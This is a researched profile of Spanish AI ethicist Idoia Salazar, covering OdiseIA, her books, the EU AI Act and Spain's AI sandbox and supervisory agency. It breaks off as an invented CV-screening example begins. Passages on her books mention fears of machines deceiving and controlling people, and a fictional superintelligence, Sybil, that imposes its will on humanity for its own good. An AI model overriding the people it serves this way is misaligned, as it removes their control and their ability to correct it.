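# Idoia Salazar on AI ethics, OdiseIA and responsible AI governance in Spain

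## Who Idoia Salazar is and how OdiseIA began

Idoia Ana Salazar García is a Spanish journalism scholar who works on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence. She teaches at CEU San Pablo University, a private Catholic university in Madrid, and is president of OdiseIA, the Observatorio del Impacto Social y Ético de la Inteligencia Artificial (Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence). The name plays on *odisea*, Spanish for odyssey, and IA, the Spanish initials for AI. OdiseIA is a non-profit association that advises companies and public bodies on the responsible use of AI, trains their staff and publishes guidance.

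Salazar's views carry weight in Spain largely because OdiseIA has worked inside the government's AI programme. On the crowdfunding site Goteo (2026), OdiseIA's leaders list among their achievements a project to define the procedures of AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, and to design a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies test AI systems against legal requirements. They also say that Salazar testified before the Senate's science committee on 6 May 2025. King Felipe VI accepted the honorary presidency of an OdiseIA hackathon in February 2025, according to Fundación Pablo VI, the Catholic foundation that hosted it. The foundation also reports that the minister for digital transformation, Óscar López, spoke at the close of another hackathon a year later. Innovaspain's yearbook, *Anuario de la Innovación en España*, listed Salazar among its AI voices, along with the secretary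 of state for AI and the head of the national research council. These examples show access to officials, but influence over their decisions is harder to document.

### Career

Salazar came to AI from journalism and the media business. She has a doctorate in journalism and was project coordinator and head of research and development at Prisa Digital, the online arm of the group that publishes the newspaper *El País*, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Idoia Ana Salazar García*. The biography gives no dates for her doctorate or her work there, so the order of her early career (thesis, industry, university) is likely but not documented.

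Salazar joined the communication faculty at Universidad CEU San Pablo and took charge of the research group SIMPAIR (Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics). The university's *Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence* names her as main researcher, with four colleagues. The group studies AI's social impact, its ethics in different professions, and how approaches to AI ethics vary between cultures. Salazar also directs a university chair in generative AI under ENIA, Spain's national AI strategy. She has written four books, including *El algoritmo y yo* ("The Algorithm and I") and *El mito del algoritmo* ("The Myth of the Algorithm").

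OdiseIA began in September 2019, and Salazar was its president by the time it presented its plans for 2020. By October 2026 she was also president and chief executive of OdiseIA4Good, the organisation OdiseIA is evolving into.

### The founding of OdiseIA

OdiseIA launched on 17 September 2019 at Google's Campus in Madrid. Fundación Pablo VI described it as the first observatory of its kind in Spain, an independent non-profit association open to companies, universities, institutions and individuals. The foundation was not a neutral source, since its director general, the jurist Jesús Avezuela, sat on the new board. The board also included Salazar; Richard Benjamins, who led work on responsible AI at the telecoms company Telefónica; the journalist Mar Cabra; Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, an air force colonel and cybersecurity specialist; the computer scientist Asunción Gómez; and Mónica Villas, an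 engineer formerly at IBM. Two senior officials attended the launch, including Francisco Polo, then secretary of state for digital affairs.

Salazar set out her reasons in an article for Fundación Pablo VI, beginning with public fear of AI. People had resisted earlier inventions too, she wrote, recalling the Luddites, the English artisans who attacked machinery in the nineteenth century. But AI unsettles people more because it appears to make decisions, which they had thought of as a human ability. She proposed dividing the work between algorithms, which can process more data than any person could, and people, who supply the context and ethics that make a decision acceptable to society. The engineers who build a system should therefore check its data for bias, and humans keep the final decision for as long as they want it. On this view, whether people should let AI make important decisions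 alone matters more than whether it will become capable of doing so.

Salazar argued that general principles seldom settle a concrete case, so OdiseIA would study specific uses of AI in specific settings, considering both the people who run an algorithm and those affected by its conclusions. It would also advise and teach. She expected the public to lose its prejudices against AI once it saw the technology used responsibly, and she warned that continued talk of machines replacing people would delay the benefits.

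The case for founding OdiseIA thus included ethics partly as a condition for AI adoption. Salazar wanted AI to spread, and thought it would spread faster and do less harm if organisations used it well. When OdiseIA later signed a cooperation agreement with CEU San Pablo, Fundación Pablo VI published an account of the association's purpose with the same order of priorities: to promote AI, but from the standpoint of responsible use.

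The founders also saw that Spanish businesses were paying too little attention to AI ethics. When they presented their plans for 2020, Fundación Pablo VI reported that only one of the 35 companies in the Ibex, Spain's main stock index, discussed the subject in its annual report. Avezuela told the same meeting that the state could not give up regulating technology, so the agenda included law as well as voluntary good practice from the start.

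Sources differ on whether Salazar founded or co-founded OdiseIA. She signed her own article as founder, and Baena (2026) still introduced her that way on 4 December 2026 in *Idoia Salazar, directora del Observatorio de la IA*, an interview for the news agency EFE. The European Science-Media Hub and Fundación Pablo VI's report on the 2020 plans call her a co-founder. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Richard Benjamins* describes Benjamins as a co-founder too. "Co-founder" is the more exact description of Salazar, since Benjamins is also credited with the founding and the board had at least seven members at the launch, though her position as the association's public face is not in doubt.

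### Members, money and the move to OdiseIA4Good

OdiseIA has a board, a president, a chief executive and a wider network of specialists. The network had more than 150 experts at the time of the CEU agreement, and over 500 according to the later Goteo campaign. The agreement shows how closely Salazar's two institutions overlap, since she sat on the joint committee set up to oversee it as OdiseIA's president while CEU employed her as a professor.

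The money comes from several directions. OdiseIA's institutional partners have included the consultancy PwC, the lawyers' mutual insurer Mutualidad de la Abogacía and the Colegio de Registradores, the professional body of Spain's property and company registrars. An early crowdfunding drive, which the Catalan digital network Punt TIC publicised, asked the public for contributions so that OdiseIA could become an independent association. Its larger projects have had institutional backers:

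- Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, is OdiseIA's partner in cAIre, a project on using AI to protect vulnerable groups, and supported the 2025 hackathon.
- The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI provided the framework for the work on AESIA and the sandbox.
- The European Defence Fund finances two military research projects, COMMANDs and HYDEF, in which OdiseIA advises on the ethical impact of AI.

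Goteo's page gives no sums for any of these, so it doesn't show which backer matters most. OdiseIA is "independent" in the sense that no single company or ministry owns it, but the list shows that it has worked with the support of a large AI developer and for the government whose AI policy it comments on. Google's involvement goes back to the venue of the launch, and its Spanish public policy director appeared among the promoters of the 2026 hackathon.

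OdiseIA4Good was first the name of the hackathon and then of a planned foundation, for which Spanish law required €30,000 in starting capital. Salazar and Benjamins asked the public for the money, offering backers rewards that ranged from a place on a "founders wall" to corporate workshops. They proposed to build AI projects for social purposes, giving examples such as decision support for doctors in public hospitals and audits of recruitment software for bias. The appeal failed, having raised €172 from four contributors against a €33,000 minimum when it closed on 31 March 2026, according to Goteo (2026).

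OdiseIA for Good's *OdiseIA lanza OdiseIA4Human, un movimiento internacional* (2026), a press release of 5 October, describes OdiseIA4Good as the "evolution" of OdiseIA, with projects in Europe, the Americas, Africa and Asia. OdiseIA4Good's website lists an observatory, a research lab, a governance hub and areas for social impact and education. The release also announces OdiseIA4Human, a movement intended to shift public discussion from AI as a threat to AI as an ally. Its plans include a report on AI and work from 2027 to 2030, a competition to imagine new professions, an open community and a summit in February 2027.

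The older body, OdiseIA, still exists. The same release lists it and OdiseIA4Good as joint promoters, and EFE was still calling Salazar president of OdiseIA two months later. In February 2026 Benjamins was chief executive of OdiseIA and Salazar its president, whereas she holds both titles at OdiseIA4Good.

### International roles

Salazar's international positions appear mainly in speaker biographies, and she or her office probably supplied the text. Her biographies on the World Economic Forum's site and for DES, a technology fair in Málaga, open with almost the same sentences. Finding a position in several biographies is therefore little more evidence than finding it in one, and better evidence comes from the organizations where she is said to hold these positions.

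That evidence is clearest for the Global AI Ethics Consortium, a network for independent academic research on AI ethics. Eleven experts formed it in April 2020, and it has since grown to more than 34 members, according to *Global AI Ethics Consortium* (2025), a page from IEAI, the AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. IEAI added a note to its launch announcement that Salazar and Benjamins had joined afterwards, so Salazar is a confirmed member but not a founding one. IEAI's list of consortium members includes OdiseIA.

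The World Economic Forum hosts a profile, *Idoia Ana Salazar Garcia*, that partly confirms her link with the Forum. The profile, which has a 2026 copyright line, places her on an expert team for AI regulation and governance. DES's *Idoia Salazar*, from June 2026, repeats the claim. Both biographies also list her as a member of UNESCO's Women4Ethical AI, and they are the evidence for her membership. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* describes Women4Ethical AI as a platform of experts who help governments and companies include women equally in the design and use of AI. OdiseIA separately reports that it belongs to UNESCO's network of civil-society and academic organisations on AI ethics, which launched on 26 June 2025 according to Globethics (2025), a founding member.

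Sources differ on Salazar's role at the European Parliament. madri+d's *Idoia Salazar García*, an undated biography, describes her as a member of the expert team of the Parliament's AI observatory, as does her World Economic Forum profile. MWC Barcelona's *Idoia Salazar*, also undated and written for the mobile industry's annual congress, lists her only among the experts who may assist the observatory. Being available to assist is a lesser role than belonging to a standing team, and it is the safer claim without confirmation from the Parliament. The June 2026 DES biography omits the role, perhaps because it had lapsed or because someone shortened the text.

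Salazar's role at *AI and Ethics*, an academic journal published by Springer, is also unclear. The madri+d biography, MIT Sloan Management Review's undated *Idoia Salazar* and her profile for 4YFN, a start-up event, all call her a "founding member". That is an unusual title at a journal, which has editors, an editorial board and reviewers, and it doesn't show what she did there. The 2026 Goteo page describes her only as collaborating with the journal.

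### Raight.ai and the EU AI Act

Salazar also has a commercial interest in the field. The World Economic Forum profile names her as co-founder and co-chief executive of Raight.ai, a company that works on responsible-AI projects internationally. DES's *Richard Benjamins* (June 2025) also lists Benjamins as co-chief executive, so the two people who led OdiseIA also led the company. Its product is a software platform for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of an organisation's AI systems, according to IRCAI's *RAIGHT AI* (2025), a listing by an AI research centre under UNESCO's auspices. The intended customers include hospitals, financial firms and public administrations. In 2025 the company was still looking for funding and customers.

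The platform checks systems against standards including the EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that OdiseIA helped the Spanish government prepare to apply. Regulation creates demand for compliance tools, so Salazar stands to gain if that demand grows. This interest is ordinary for a specialist and is not evidence that it shaped her advice, but it is relevant to readers of her arguments for regulation. Her June 2026 DES biography does not mention the company.

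The EU AI Act sorts AI mostly by what people use it for, and imposes stricter duties where the possible harm is greater. Systems built on the same language model can therefore fall under any of the Act's risk levels.

The Act prohibits an employer from using the model to infer workers' emotions from their faces during video calls, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits a few other uses, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. If the employer used the model to rank job applicants, the system would be high-risk. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, control the quality of the data, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight, so that a person can understand, check and overrule the output. A customer-service chatbot carries a lighter transparency duty, which requires that customers be able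 to know they are dealing with a machine. Used as a spam filter, the model would pose minimal risk, and the Act would add no specific requirements for it. The levels can combine, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants must meet both the high-risk requirements and the transparency duty.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build into many different products. Because their developers cannot foresee every use, the Act regulates the model itself. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also test them, including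 with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

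## What her books and articles argue

Salazar writes mainly for readers with no technical training. Between 2006 and November 2026 she published five books, two of them with Richard Benjamins. The first is about searching the web, and the other four are about AI. In those four, she keeps returning to the idea that AI's effect on people depends on what they choose to delegate to it.

### The early books

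*Las profundidades de Internet* ("The Depths of the Internet") came out in 2006. In the subtitle, Salazar promises readers information that conventional search engines don't find and a look at the web's "intelligent future". Search engines discover pages mainly by following links, so they can miss records that a library database shows only after someone fills in a search form. The "intelligent future" was probably the semantic web, a plan to label online data so that programs could interpret it. Salazar had worked on European semantic web projects at Prisa, according to her biography in Fundación Pablo VI's *La revolución de los robots*, which also lists the title and date of the 2006 book.

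The same page introduces her second book, *La revolución de los robots* ("The Robot Revolution"). The biography doesn't mention OdiseIA, so the book probably predates the association's launch in September 2019. Salazar wrote it for people who see technology as a threat to their privacy, work or contact with others. She argues that AI should extend human abilities rather than replace them, and that its role should depend on what is at stake. In her view, machines may take over mechanical work and low-impact decisions, while people and machines should share more complex decisions, such as those in medicine and law, with each making the other more efficient.

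Salazar is recommending this rather than predicting it, since she adds that the outcome depends on people. A doctor and a diagnostic program that share a decision will sometimes disagree, and in her article for OdiseIA's launch Salazar gave the final decision to the human. The doctor must still judge when to overrule the program, because always doing so would lose the benefit of its accuracy and never doing so would mean the decision was no longer shared.

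### The myths in *El mito del algoritmo*

Benjamins and Salazar, in *El mito del algoritmo*, took on popular fears about AI one by one. Anaya Multimedia published the book during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its subtitle, *Cuentos y cuentas de la Inteligencia Artificial*, is a pun on the Spanish words for tales and accounts: the authors tell the tale, then give an account of what the technology can do. Twenty-five guests contribute, among them the AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras and the chess journalist Leontxo García. The publisher's preview, which consists of the contents list, some chapter openings and sample pages, covers these fears:

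- Machines will deceive people and control them.
- Companies and governments will collect so much data that nobody has any privacy.
- Robots will kill in war, and a machine may end up with its finger on the red button.
- AI will beat humans at everything.
- Robots will take people's jobs.
- People will fall in love with robots, which may or may not love them back.
- The technological singularity will arrive, meaning that machines will improve themselves until humans can no longer keep up.

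The remaining chapter is about AI's benefits in epidemics, natural disasters and famines. One example is a World Bank study with Telefónica Research that used mobile phone data to estimate poverty in Guatemala. Benjamins worked for Telefónica, so he knew this kind of project firsthand and had a stake in its reputation.

The chapter on control opens with Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could mean the end of the human race. The authors' answer is more hedged than the back cover's promise to help readers dismantle "unfounded fears". They write that the myth need not be false or impossible, though it is not "true and plausible" either. They then ask whether people will one day trust machines enough to delegate any part of their daily routine to them, which suggests that humans would lose control by giving it away.

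Salazar's newest book, *Ya están aquí* ("They Are Already Here") (Salazar, 2026), is about systems that do what she imagined in the earlier one. According to the publisher's synopsis, companies and governments already use "universal AI assistants" that act for people instead of just answering them. In an example from the synopsis, an assistant has rearranged its user's diary, replied to messages and prepared decisions before the user wakes up.

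However, the argument for careful delegation holds only if a system does what its users asked and they can take the task back. Delegation would not be enough if an AI agent pursued a goal that nobody gave it. Benjamins and Salazar imagine such a case in their epilogue, a story about Sybil, a superintelligence of the late twenty-first century. Sybil has imposed its will on humans to save them from extinction, and cannot understand why they object.

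Their answer to the fear of competition is more dated. The chapter's title gives the score as "Robots, 1 / Humanity, 0", and the last section changes it to a draw. They argue that humans needn't compete with AI because it already complements human work. Their examples are a teaching assistant at Georgia Tech that students discovered to be software; Heliograf, a program that produced about 850 articles for *The Washington Post* in its first year; and Betterment, an investment platform that automates portfolio management.

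These examples only partly support the conclusion. A newsroom as a whole may gain from Heliograf, but the program wrote articles that a reporter could have written, and the Georgia Tech software answered questions in place of a person. By late 2026, AI agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In such work, the human contribution can shrink to choosing the problem and checking the result. Benjamins and Salazar can still argue that people *should* keep a role in important decisions, but they can no longer base that argument on people and AI being evenly matched in ability.

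### Living with algorithms

In *El algoritmo y yo* (2021), Salazar and Benjamins shifted their focus from fears to habits. The back cover names them both, while CEU San Pablo's research portal lists the book under Salazar García, with 368 pages and a publication date of 23 September 2021. Global CIO Forum's speaker biography, *Dr. Idoia Salazar*, credits Benjamins only with *El mito del algoritmo*.

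The book follows an ordinary week. Monday covers companionship, democracy and work, Tuesday health, Wednesday education, Thursday ethics and regulation, and the remaining days shopping, travel and leisure. Each day ends with a short guide to living with AI.

Much of the advice depends on knowing how a particular system works. A film service that recommends titles similar to those a customer has watched will make better recommendations if the customer starts by watching many favourites. One that relies on a personal profile will make better recommendations if the customer fills it in and rates the suggestions. But customers can do little about collaborative filtering, which bases its suggestions on what other people with similar choices watched or bought.

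In the health guide, Salazar and Benjamins explain that developers usually train a diagnostic system to minimise the total number of false positives and false negatives, which makes sense only if both do equal harm. With Covid-19, a false positive confined a healthy family at home, whereas a false negative let an infected person go out and infect others. Developers should therefore have accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cases. This choice is ethical as well as technical, and a patient who understands it can ask a doctor better questions.

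The book ends with seven recommendations. People should ask "should I?" where they now say "I can", and should check whether a problem needs AI at all. They should also keep making decisions themselves, because their minds may weaken if they leave too many to algorithms, as muscles did when machines took over physical work. The authors predict "gyms for the mind". In *Ya están aquí*, Salazar extends this worry to assistants that can manage part of a person's life, and asks what people can delegate and what they must protect.

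Salazar and Benjamins also tell readers that an algorithm only ever offers an option, so the ultimate responsibility is always the reader's, "at least for now". This is sensible as advice to think before obeying, but it puts too much of the blame on users, because the two also warn that people often follow recommendations unconsciously and that deep-learning systems are hard to understand. The later EU AI Act places most of the duties for high-risk systems on the companies that provide them.

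### Journalism and disinformation

*El algoritmo y yo* covers journalism, Salazar's original field, under the heading "My personal journalist". She and Benjamins ask how newsrooms can adopt AI without distorting the profession, and they answer with examples from American news organisations rather than their own data. They expect "augmented journalism", in which reporters hand documentation and analysis to software, which also writes simple stories from sources that a programmer has chosen. The *Los Angeles Times* had a program that published earthquake reports with no human involvement. The Associated Press automated company earnings reports and baseball tables, and calculated that this freed 20% of its staff's time, which went into longer and deeper reporting.

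The 20% is the agency's own estimate, and it is for an older, safer kind of software that turned structured data, such as a company's quarterly figures, into sentences, so an editor could trace an error to the data or the template. Generative AI can write about anything and may invent facts, and checking every claim uses up some of the time saved. Salazar and Benjamins saw the main drawback as ethical, because readers already doubted journalists' ethics before a machine appeared to be making the decisions.

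The journalist Alfredo Urdaci, a guest contributor, welcomes the prospect of AI that adapts stories to each reader's interests. Benjamins and Salazar had described the same ability as a danger in *El mito del algoritmo*, where they discuss Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used Facebook data to build psychological profiles of voters. They write that false stories had earlier been mostly a way to earn advertising money from clicks, but that after Cambridge Analytica the main problem was that social networks delivered such stories to the people most inclined to believe them.

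They also compare two American presidential campaigns and ask whether their uses of Facebook were really so different. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign used Facebook to collect data on volunteers and their friends, within the platform's terms, and won admiration for innovation. When Donald Trump's campaign used Facebook in 2016, many people called it manipulation. The comparison is a fair challenge to readers who judge a technique by the candidate, although a detailed profile doesn't prove that the message changed anyone's vote.

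Facebook changed its algorithm to measure how soon users returned after clicking on a headline, since a quick return suggested that the story had disappointed them. Other companies built detection tools. Benjamins and Salazar thought that even hundreds of such tools would not be enough without more alert readers, so their remedy is education.

Generative AI has made this remedy harder to apply. In *Inteligencia artificial*, a 2023 magazine issue from Bifurcaciones to which Salazar also contributed, Benjamins warned that ChatGPT could produce enormous amounts of disinformation very quickly. Deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio that falsely show real people, add to the difficulty. General education can teach readers to distrust a lurid headline, but not to reliably recognize a fake voice. They need to know where a recording came from, and that depends on publishers and platforms.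 The EU AI Act accordingly requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, with some exceptions.

### The case for public education

Salazar recommends education for more than countering false news. In "Una ética para los robots" ("An Ethics for Robots"), her article for Fundación Pablo VI on OdiseIA's launch, she called it fundamental to ending prejudice and letting people concentrate on AI's real advantages and drawbacks. The article begins with the Spanish Royal Academy's definition of intelligence as the ability to understand or to solve problems. Salazar wrote that people usually call a decision intelligent only if it also takes account of context, including ethics. She thought algorithms could not yet do this and proposed teaching them human ethics, "provided that we can boast of having any".

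She had made a similar argument in *La revolución de los robots*. She wrote that the transition might be "a gentle stroll" instead of a source of social division if someone explained AI's benefits and drawbacks to citizens without jargon. In *El algoritmo y yo*, she and Benjamins applied the idea to schools, which they wanted to teach creativity, critical thinking, communication and collaboration alongside traditional knowledge. They were cautious about robot teachers, observing that a humanoid robot at first holds a class's attention, mostly through novelty, and that human teachers will remain very important.

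One weakness of the case is the assumption that knowledge reduces fear. Researchers in science communication call this the deficit model, and have criticised it for decades because people who know more about a technology don't always like it more. Someone who learns how a recruitment algorithm works may have better reasons to oppose it. Salazar partly allows for this by including the drawbacks in what people should learn, but she also expects education to make them more welcoming, and the two aims can conflict. Her public statements lean towards adoption. The headline of a September 2026 interview by Casado (2026), *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA): La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si no aprovecha la IA*, attributes to her the claim that humanity will disappear if it fails to use AI.

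The OdiseIA4Human campaign of October 2026 makes the case in a new way. OdiseIA for Good calls for "human–human alignment", meaning that people should agree on which values to protect and what limits to set before they ask AI to align with human values. This is a useful reminder that "human values" are not a settled list. But societies have never agreed on their values, and developers are releasing new systems in the meantime. Even if people agreed completely, developers would still have to solve the technical problem of making an AI system act on the chosen values.

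### Machine feeling and robot rights

Salazar's views on emotional machines changed less than her phrasing between 2020 and 2026. In her 2023 essay for Bifurcaciones, "¿Podría ser un robot capaz de amar?" ("Could a robot be capable of love?"), she reused a chapter heading and some passages from *El mito del algoritmo*. She discussed the films *A.I.* and *Her*, then Sophia, a humanoid robot whose face can display more than 60 feelings. She wrote that it was hard to predict whether machines would ever have emotions, but that for the time being AI had none and could only simulate them.

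By December 2026 she was more categorical. The headline of her 4 December EFE interview with Raúl Casado quotes her: "Ninguna IA te quiere; solo te calcula" ("No AI loves you; it only calculates you"). According to the summary, AI can simulate empathy and affection, but people shouldn't confuse its responses with emotions. The claim about present systems is the same as in 2023. The headline omits the uncertainty about the future, perhaps because headlines are short, and addresses users who may already feel loved by AI.

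Whether an AI system feels anything is a separate question from whether people become attached to it, and neither answer determines what legal status the system should have.

The best objection to her claim about feeling concerns the word "only". Functionalists, philosophers who define mental states by what they do rather than what they consist of, hold that a suitable computation could amount to an emotion. If they are right, showing that a system calculates doesn't show that it feels nothing. In the same magazine issue, Benjamins argued that ChatGPT could not reason because it was a statistical model that predicted words. Models that grew out of the same method now solve open mathematical problems, so his description of the mechanism was a poor guide to what they could do.

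Salazar has a good reply, because reasoning and feeling call for different evidence. A proof can be correct however the system found it, but a declaration of love may be an imitation. Language models learn from human writing and would produce affectionate sentences whether or not they felt anything. Her 2023 statement that AI has no emotions "today" still claims more than anyone can demonstrate, but it is a reasonable judgement on the evidence. Saying that AI "only calculates" adds a theory of mind that she would have to defend separately.

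People do become attached to AI. Salazar's example was Akihiko Kondo, a Japanese man who spent more than €17,000 on an unofficial wedding to Hatsune Miku, a virtual singer who appears as a hologram. Researchers at Spain's national research council and the Polytechnic University of Valencia have since studied people who fall in love with someone who exists only on a screen. One of the researchers, José Luis Martín Navarro, discussed this in Onda Cero's *¿Se puede enamorar alguien de la Inteligencia Artificial?* (2026).

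Such attachments limit what Salazar's warning can achieve. Iason Gabriel, an ethicist at Google DeepMind, observed in ElHuffPost's *El aviso del filósofo que estudia los riesgos de humanizar* (2026) that people tend to treat AI as a person even when they know it isn't one. If so, telling users that a chatbot doesn't love them will not always end the attachment, and how companies design chatbots matters as much as what users know. Not every attachment is harmful, however. In *El algoritmo y yo*, the physicist José Ignacio Latorre predicts that kind artificial voices will make old age less lonely, provided the law sets limits. Salazar and Benjamins insist in the same book that AI has not come to replace human relationships.

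Legal status need not depend on the capacity to feel, since companies are legal persons and in most countries animals, which feel pain, are not. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", mainly to settle who pays for the damage they cause. Salazar insists that responsibility stays with people, which counts against that idea, though she and Benjamins qualified her position with "at least for now".

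They were sceptical about Sophia, the robot to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship. In *El mito del algoritmo* they attributed the decision partly to the irrationality surrounding new technology, and noted that the robot seemed to have more rights than Saudi women. They added that citizenship also brings duties, and asked whether Sophia would ever pay tax. In the 2023 essay, which leaves out the citizenship episode, Salazar called for new laws and a specific ethics to govern how humans and AI live together, whether or not machines come to feel. She did not propose rights for the machines themselves.

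## OdiseIA's guidance for companies and its work with the Spanish government

Salazar and Benjamins wrote their books for individuals, but OdiseIA produced a project for companies called GuIA. The name combines "guía", the Spanish word for guide, with IA, the Spanish abbreviation for AI. By July 2021 OdiseIA had found 150 statements and frameworks on AI ethics around the world. It thought there was still a wide gap between their general concepts and what companies did in practice, which it intended GuIA to close.

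### GuIA

OdiseIA presented the project online on 27 November 2020, with the state secretariat for digitalisation and AI (SEDIA), IBM, Google, Microsoft and Telefónica taking part (Panorama Audiovisual, 2020). The consultancy PwC began the work in June 2021, without charge, and sponsored the project along with Google and Microsoft. The resulting 230-page guide, *GuIA de buenas prácticas en el uso de la inteligencia artificial ética*, dates from February 2022.

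More than 30 people contributed to GuIA. Juan Manuel Belloto, who directed it, writes that the guide would have been impossible without Salazar and Benjamins, but the credits don't show who wrote which passage. The guide is therefore evidence of what OdiseIA recommended, but only indirect evidence of what Salazar thinks.

The team studied 27 of the 150 initiatives in detail and identified the eight most common principles. It matched each principle with the relevant law, then with tools and management procedures for putting it into practice. About 140 pages describe the approaches of Google, Microsoft and IBM, and ten more describe Telefónica's.

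A company following the guide first chooses the principles that matter most in its sector, such as safety in a factory or explainability in a hospital. It then estimates how much harm an error could do, considering severity, scale and probability. A missed cancer, for example, is more serious than a bad film recommendation. Next it trains its staff, gives project teams a questionnaire and uses technical tools to correct the problems they find. If an unacceptable risk remains, OdiseIA advises against using AI for that purpose.

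Telefónica's procedure is the clearest example of turning a principle into a check. The people responsible for a product fill in an online questionnaire while they design it. To test for fairness, they must say whether the data include sensitive variables such as sex or nationality, and whether correlations between variables could bias the model. If they have doubts, they ask a "responsible AI champion", a colleague who does this alongside their regular job. The champion can pass a hard case to a central team, which can pass it to the company's Responsible Business Office. Telefónica trained more than 3,500 employees in AI and its ethics.

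Telefónica's process has a weak point because it depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. The company chose to have employees escalate concerns when needed rather than seek approval from above, assuming that everyone wants to implement AI ethically. But a product manager with a launch date has a reason to answer the questionnaire in the project's favor. Reviewing a sample of projects that nobody had escalated would show how often that happens.

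Telefónica built this procedure for itself, so its experience is not evidence that GuIA works. The guide contains no example of a company that had applied GuIA, which is unsurprising in a first edition. OdiseIA announced a second phase in which more than 50 companies would help adapt the guide to ten sectors over 18 months, beginning with insurance, health and advertising. The insurers Mapfre and Generali and the hospital group Quirónsalud had already agreed to take part. Their interest is encouraging, but helping to write the guide is easier for companies than changing their products to follow it.

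### AESIA and the regulatory sandbox

Spain started building its AI institutions before the EU had agreed on the AI Act. The budget law of December 2021 authorised the government to promote a law creating AESIA, and a decree of 22 August 2023 approved the agency's statute (BOE, *Real Decreto 729/2023*, 2023). AESIA has its own legal personality and assets and manages its own affairs. Its governing council appoints and dismisses the director on the president's proposal, and can set up working groups of independent experts (ESMARTCITY, 2023).

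A second decree, BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023), set up the sandbox on 8 November 2023. Its purpose was to find out how companies could meet the requirements for high-risk systems and to turn the findings into guides for everyone else. Applications opened more than a year later, on 23 December 2024, and closed after a month.

Under SEDIA's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025), applicants could earn up to 30 points out of 100 for social or business impact, 25 for the type of organisation (with small firms and start-ups as examples), 20 for innovation and only 5 for explainability and transparency. This weighting makes sense if the aim was to choose instructive test cases, since the government would have learned little from a system that already met every requirement. It also means that selection was not a sign of ethical quality.

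SEDIA admitted the two best applicants in each sector, provided they reached the minimum scores, and added one more for variety. As a result, the Galician health service missed out with a score of 67.5 because two medical systems had done better, while a recruitment company got in with 54. SEDIA's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) lists the twelve winners, including a credit-scoring system, a tool that processes transcripts of emergency calls, an age-verification system and an Airbus assistant for machine operators. No system from education, migration or justice qualified, so the sandbox tested nothing in these three areas, where a wrong decision can do serious harm.

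SEDIA planned five phases over 12 to 13 months:

1. Participants took classes on the requirements and the draft guides.
2. They compared their systems with the requirements and agreed on a plan to fix the gaps.
3. They made the changes, with help from independent experts.
4. They assessed their own systems against each guide and declared that they complied. AESIA and SEDIA examined the documents, and participants went through a simulated conformity assessment.
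5. They prepared and carried out a plan for monitoring the system once it was in use.

Participants were neither charged nor paid. Those who finished were to receive a certificate of participation and an evaluation report. The certificate was not legal approval of the product, and participants still had to obey any other law covering their sector.

AESIA published 16 practical guides in December 2025 (*Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published*, 2025). They include checklists but are not binding. The sandbox closed on 12 June 2026, when eleven systems received diplomas, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). It cost about €4.3 million, funded by Spain's recovery plan. An AI bill the government approved on 26 May 2026 would let other supervisory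 authorities open sandboxes in their own sectors, and AESIA announced that new calls would follow.

### What OdiseIA did for the government

Salazar's biographies tend to describe this work in the present tense and without detail. Her World Economic Forum profile describes her as "working on" the sandbox, the national AI seal and AESIA. The evidence is firmest for her work on the seal, a quality mark for AI systems that was one of the measures in Spain's national AI strategy.

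On 20 July 2023 the economy ministry awarded the contract for the seal to a temporary joint venture of Deloitte and OdiseIA, the lower of two bidders. BOE's *Anuncio de formalización de contratos* (2023) gives the price as €1,644,628, financed with EU funds. The notice doesn't give OdiseIA's share of the money or show what the partners delivered.

Another lot in the same tender covered a plan to protect vulnerable groups and a plan to raise awareness and trust. It went to NTT Data for €1,074,050, according to BOE's *Anuncio de formalización de contratos* (2023), published three days earlier. The tender's title also mentions studies of "environments for experimentation" with AI, which sounds like the sandbox. OdiseIA may have worked on the sandbox through its contract, but the notices don't assign those studies to either lot.

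Salazar was not one of the 40 unpaid experts who advised sandbox participants. The list in SEDIA's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), signed that June, includes Adrián González Sánchez, a name that also appears in OdiseIA's GuIA team, and Asunción Gómez-Pérez, apparently the computer scientist from OdiseIA's founding board. The experts served as independent individuals, so their participation doesn't mean OdiseIA had a role. Salazar's absence also doesn't rule out earlier work on the sandbox's design, which OdiseIA's leaders claimed in their Goteo appeal. The claim that OdiseIA helped define AESIA's procedures likewise rests on the word of OdiseIA and its president.

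From April to July 2021, at SEDIA's invitation, OdiseIA also trained more than 100 civil servants in AI and AI ethics. They rated the course 8.8 out of 10 on average, according to OdiseIA, though this satisfaction score doesn't measure what they learned. The course shows that OdiseIA's relationship with the government began two years before the seal contract.

### A CV-screening tool under the AI Act

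Two of the twelve sandbox systems, an Adevinta Jobs tool that ranks applicants and Shakers' AI Matchmaker, came from the employment sector. The information participants gave the government is confidential, so the following example is invented. Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants for an employer.

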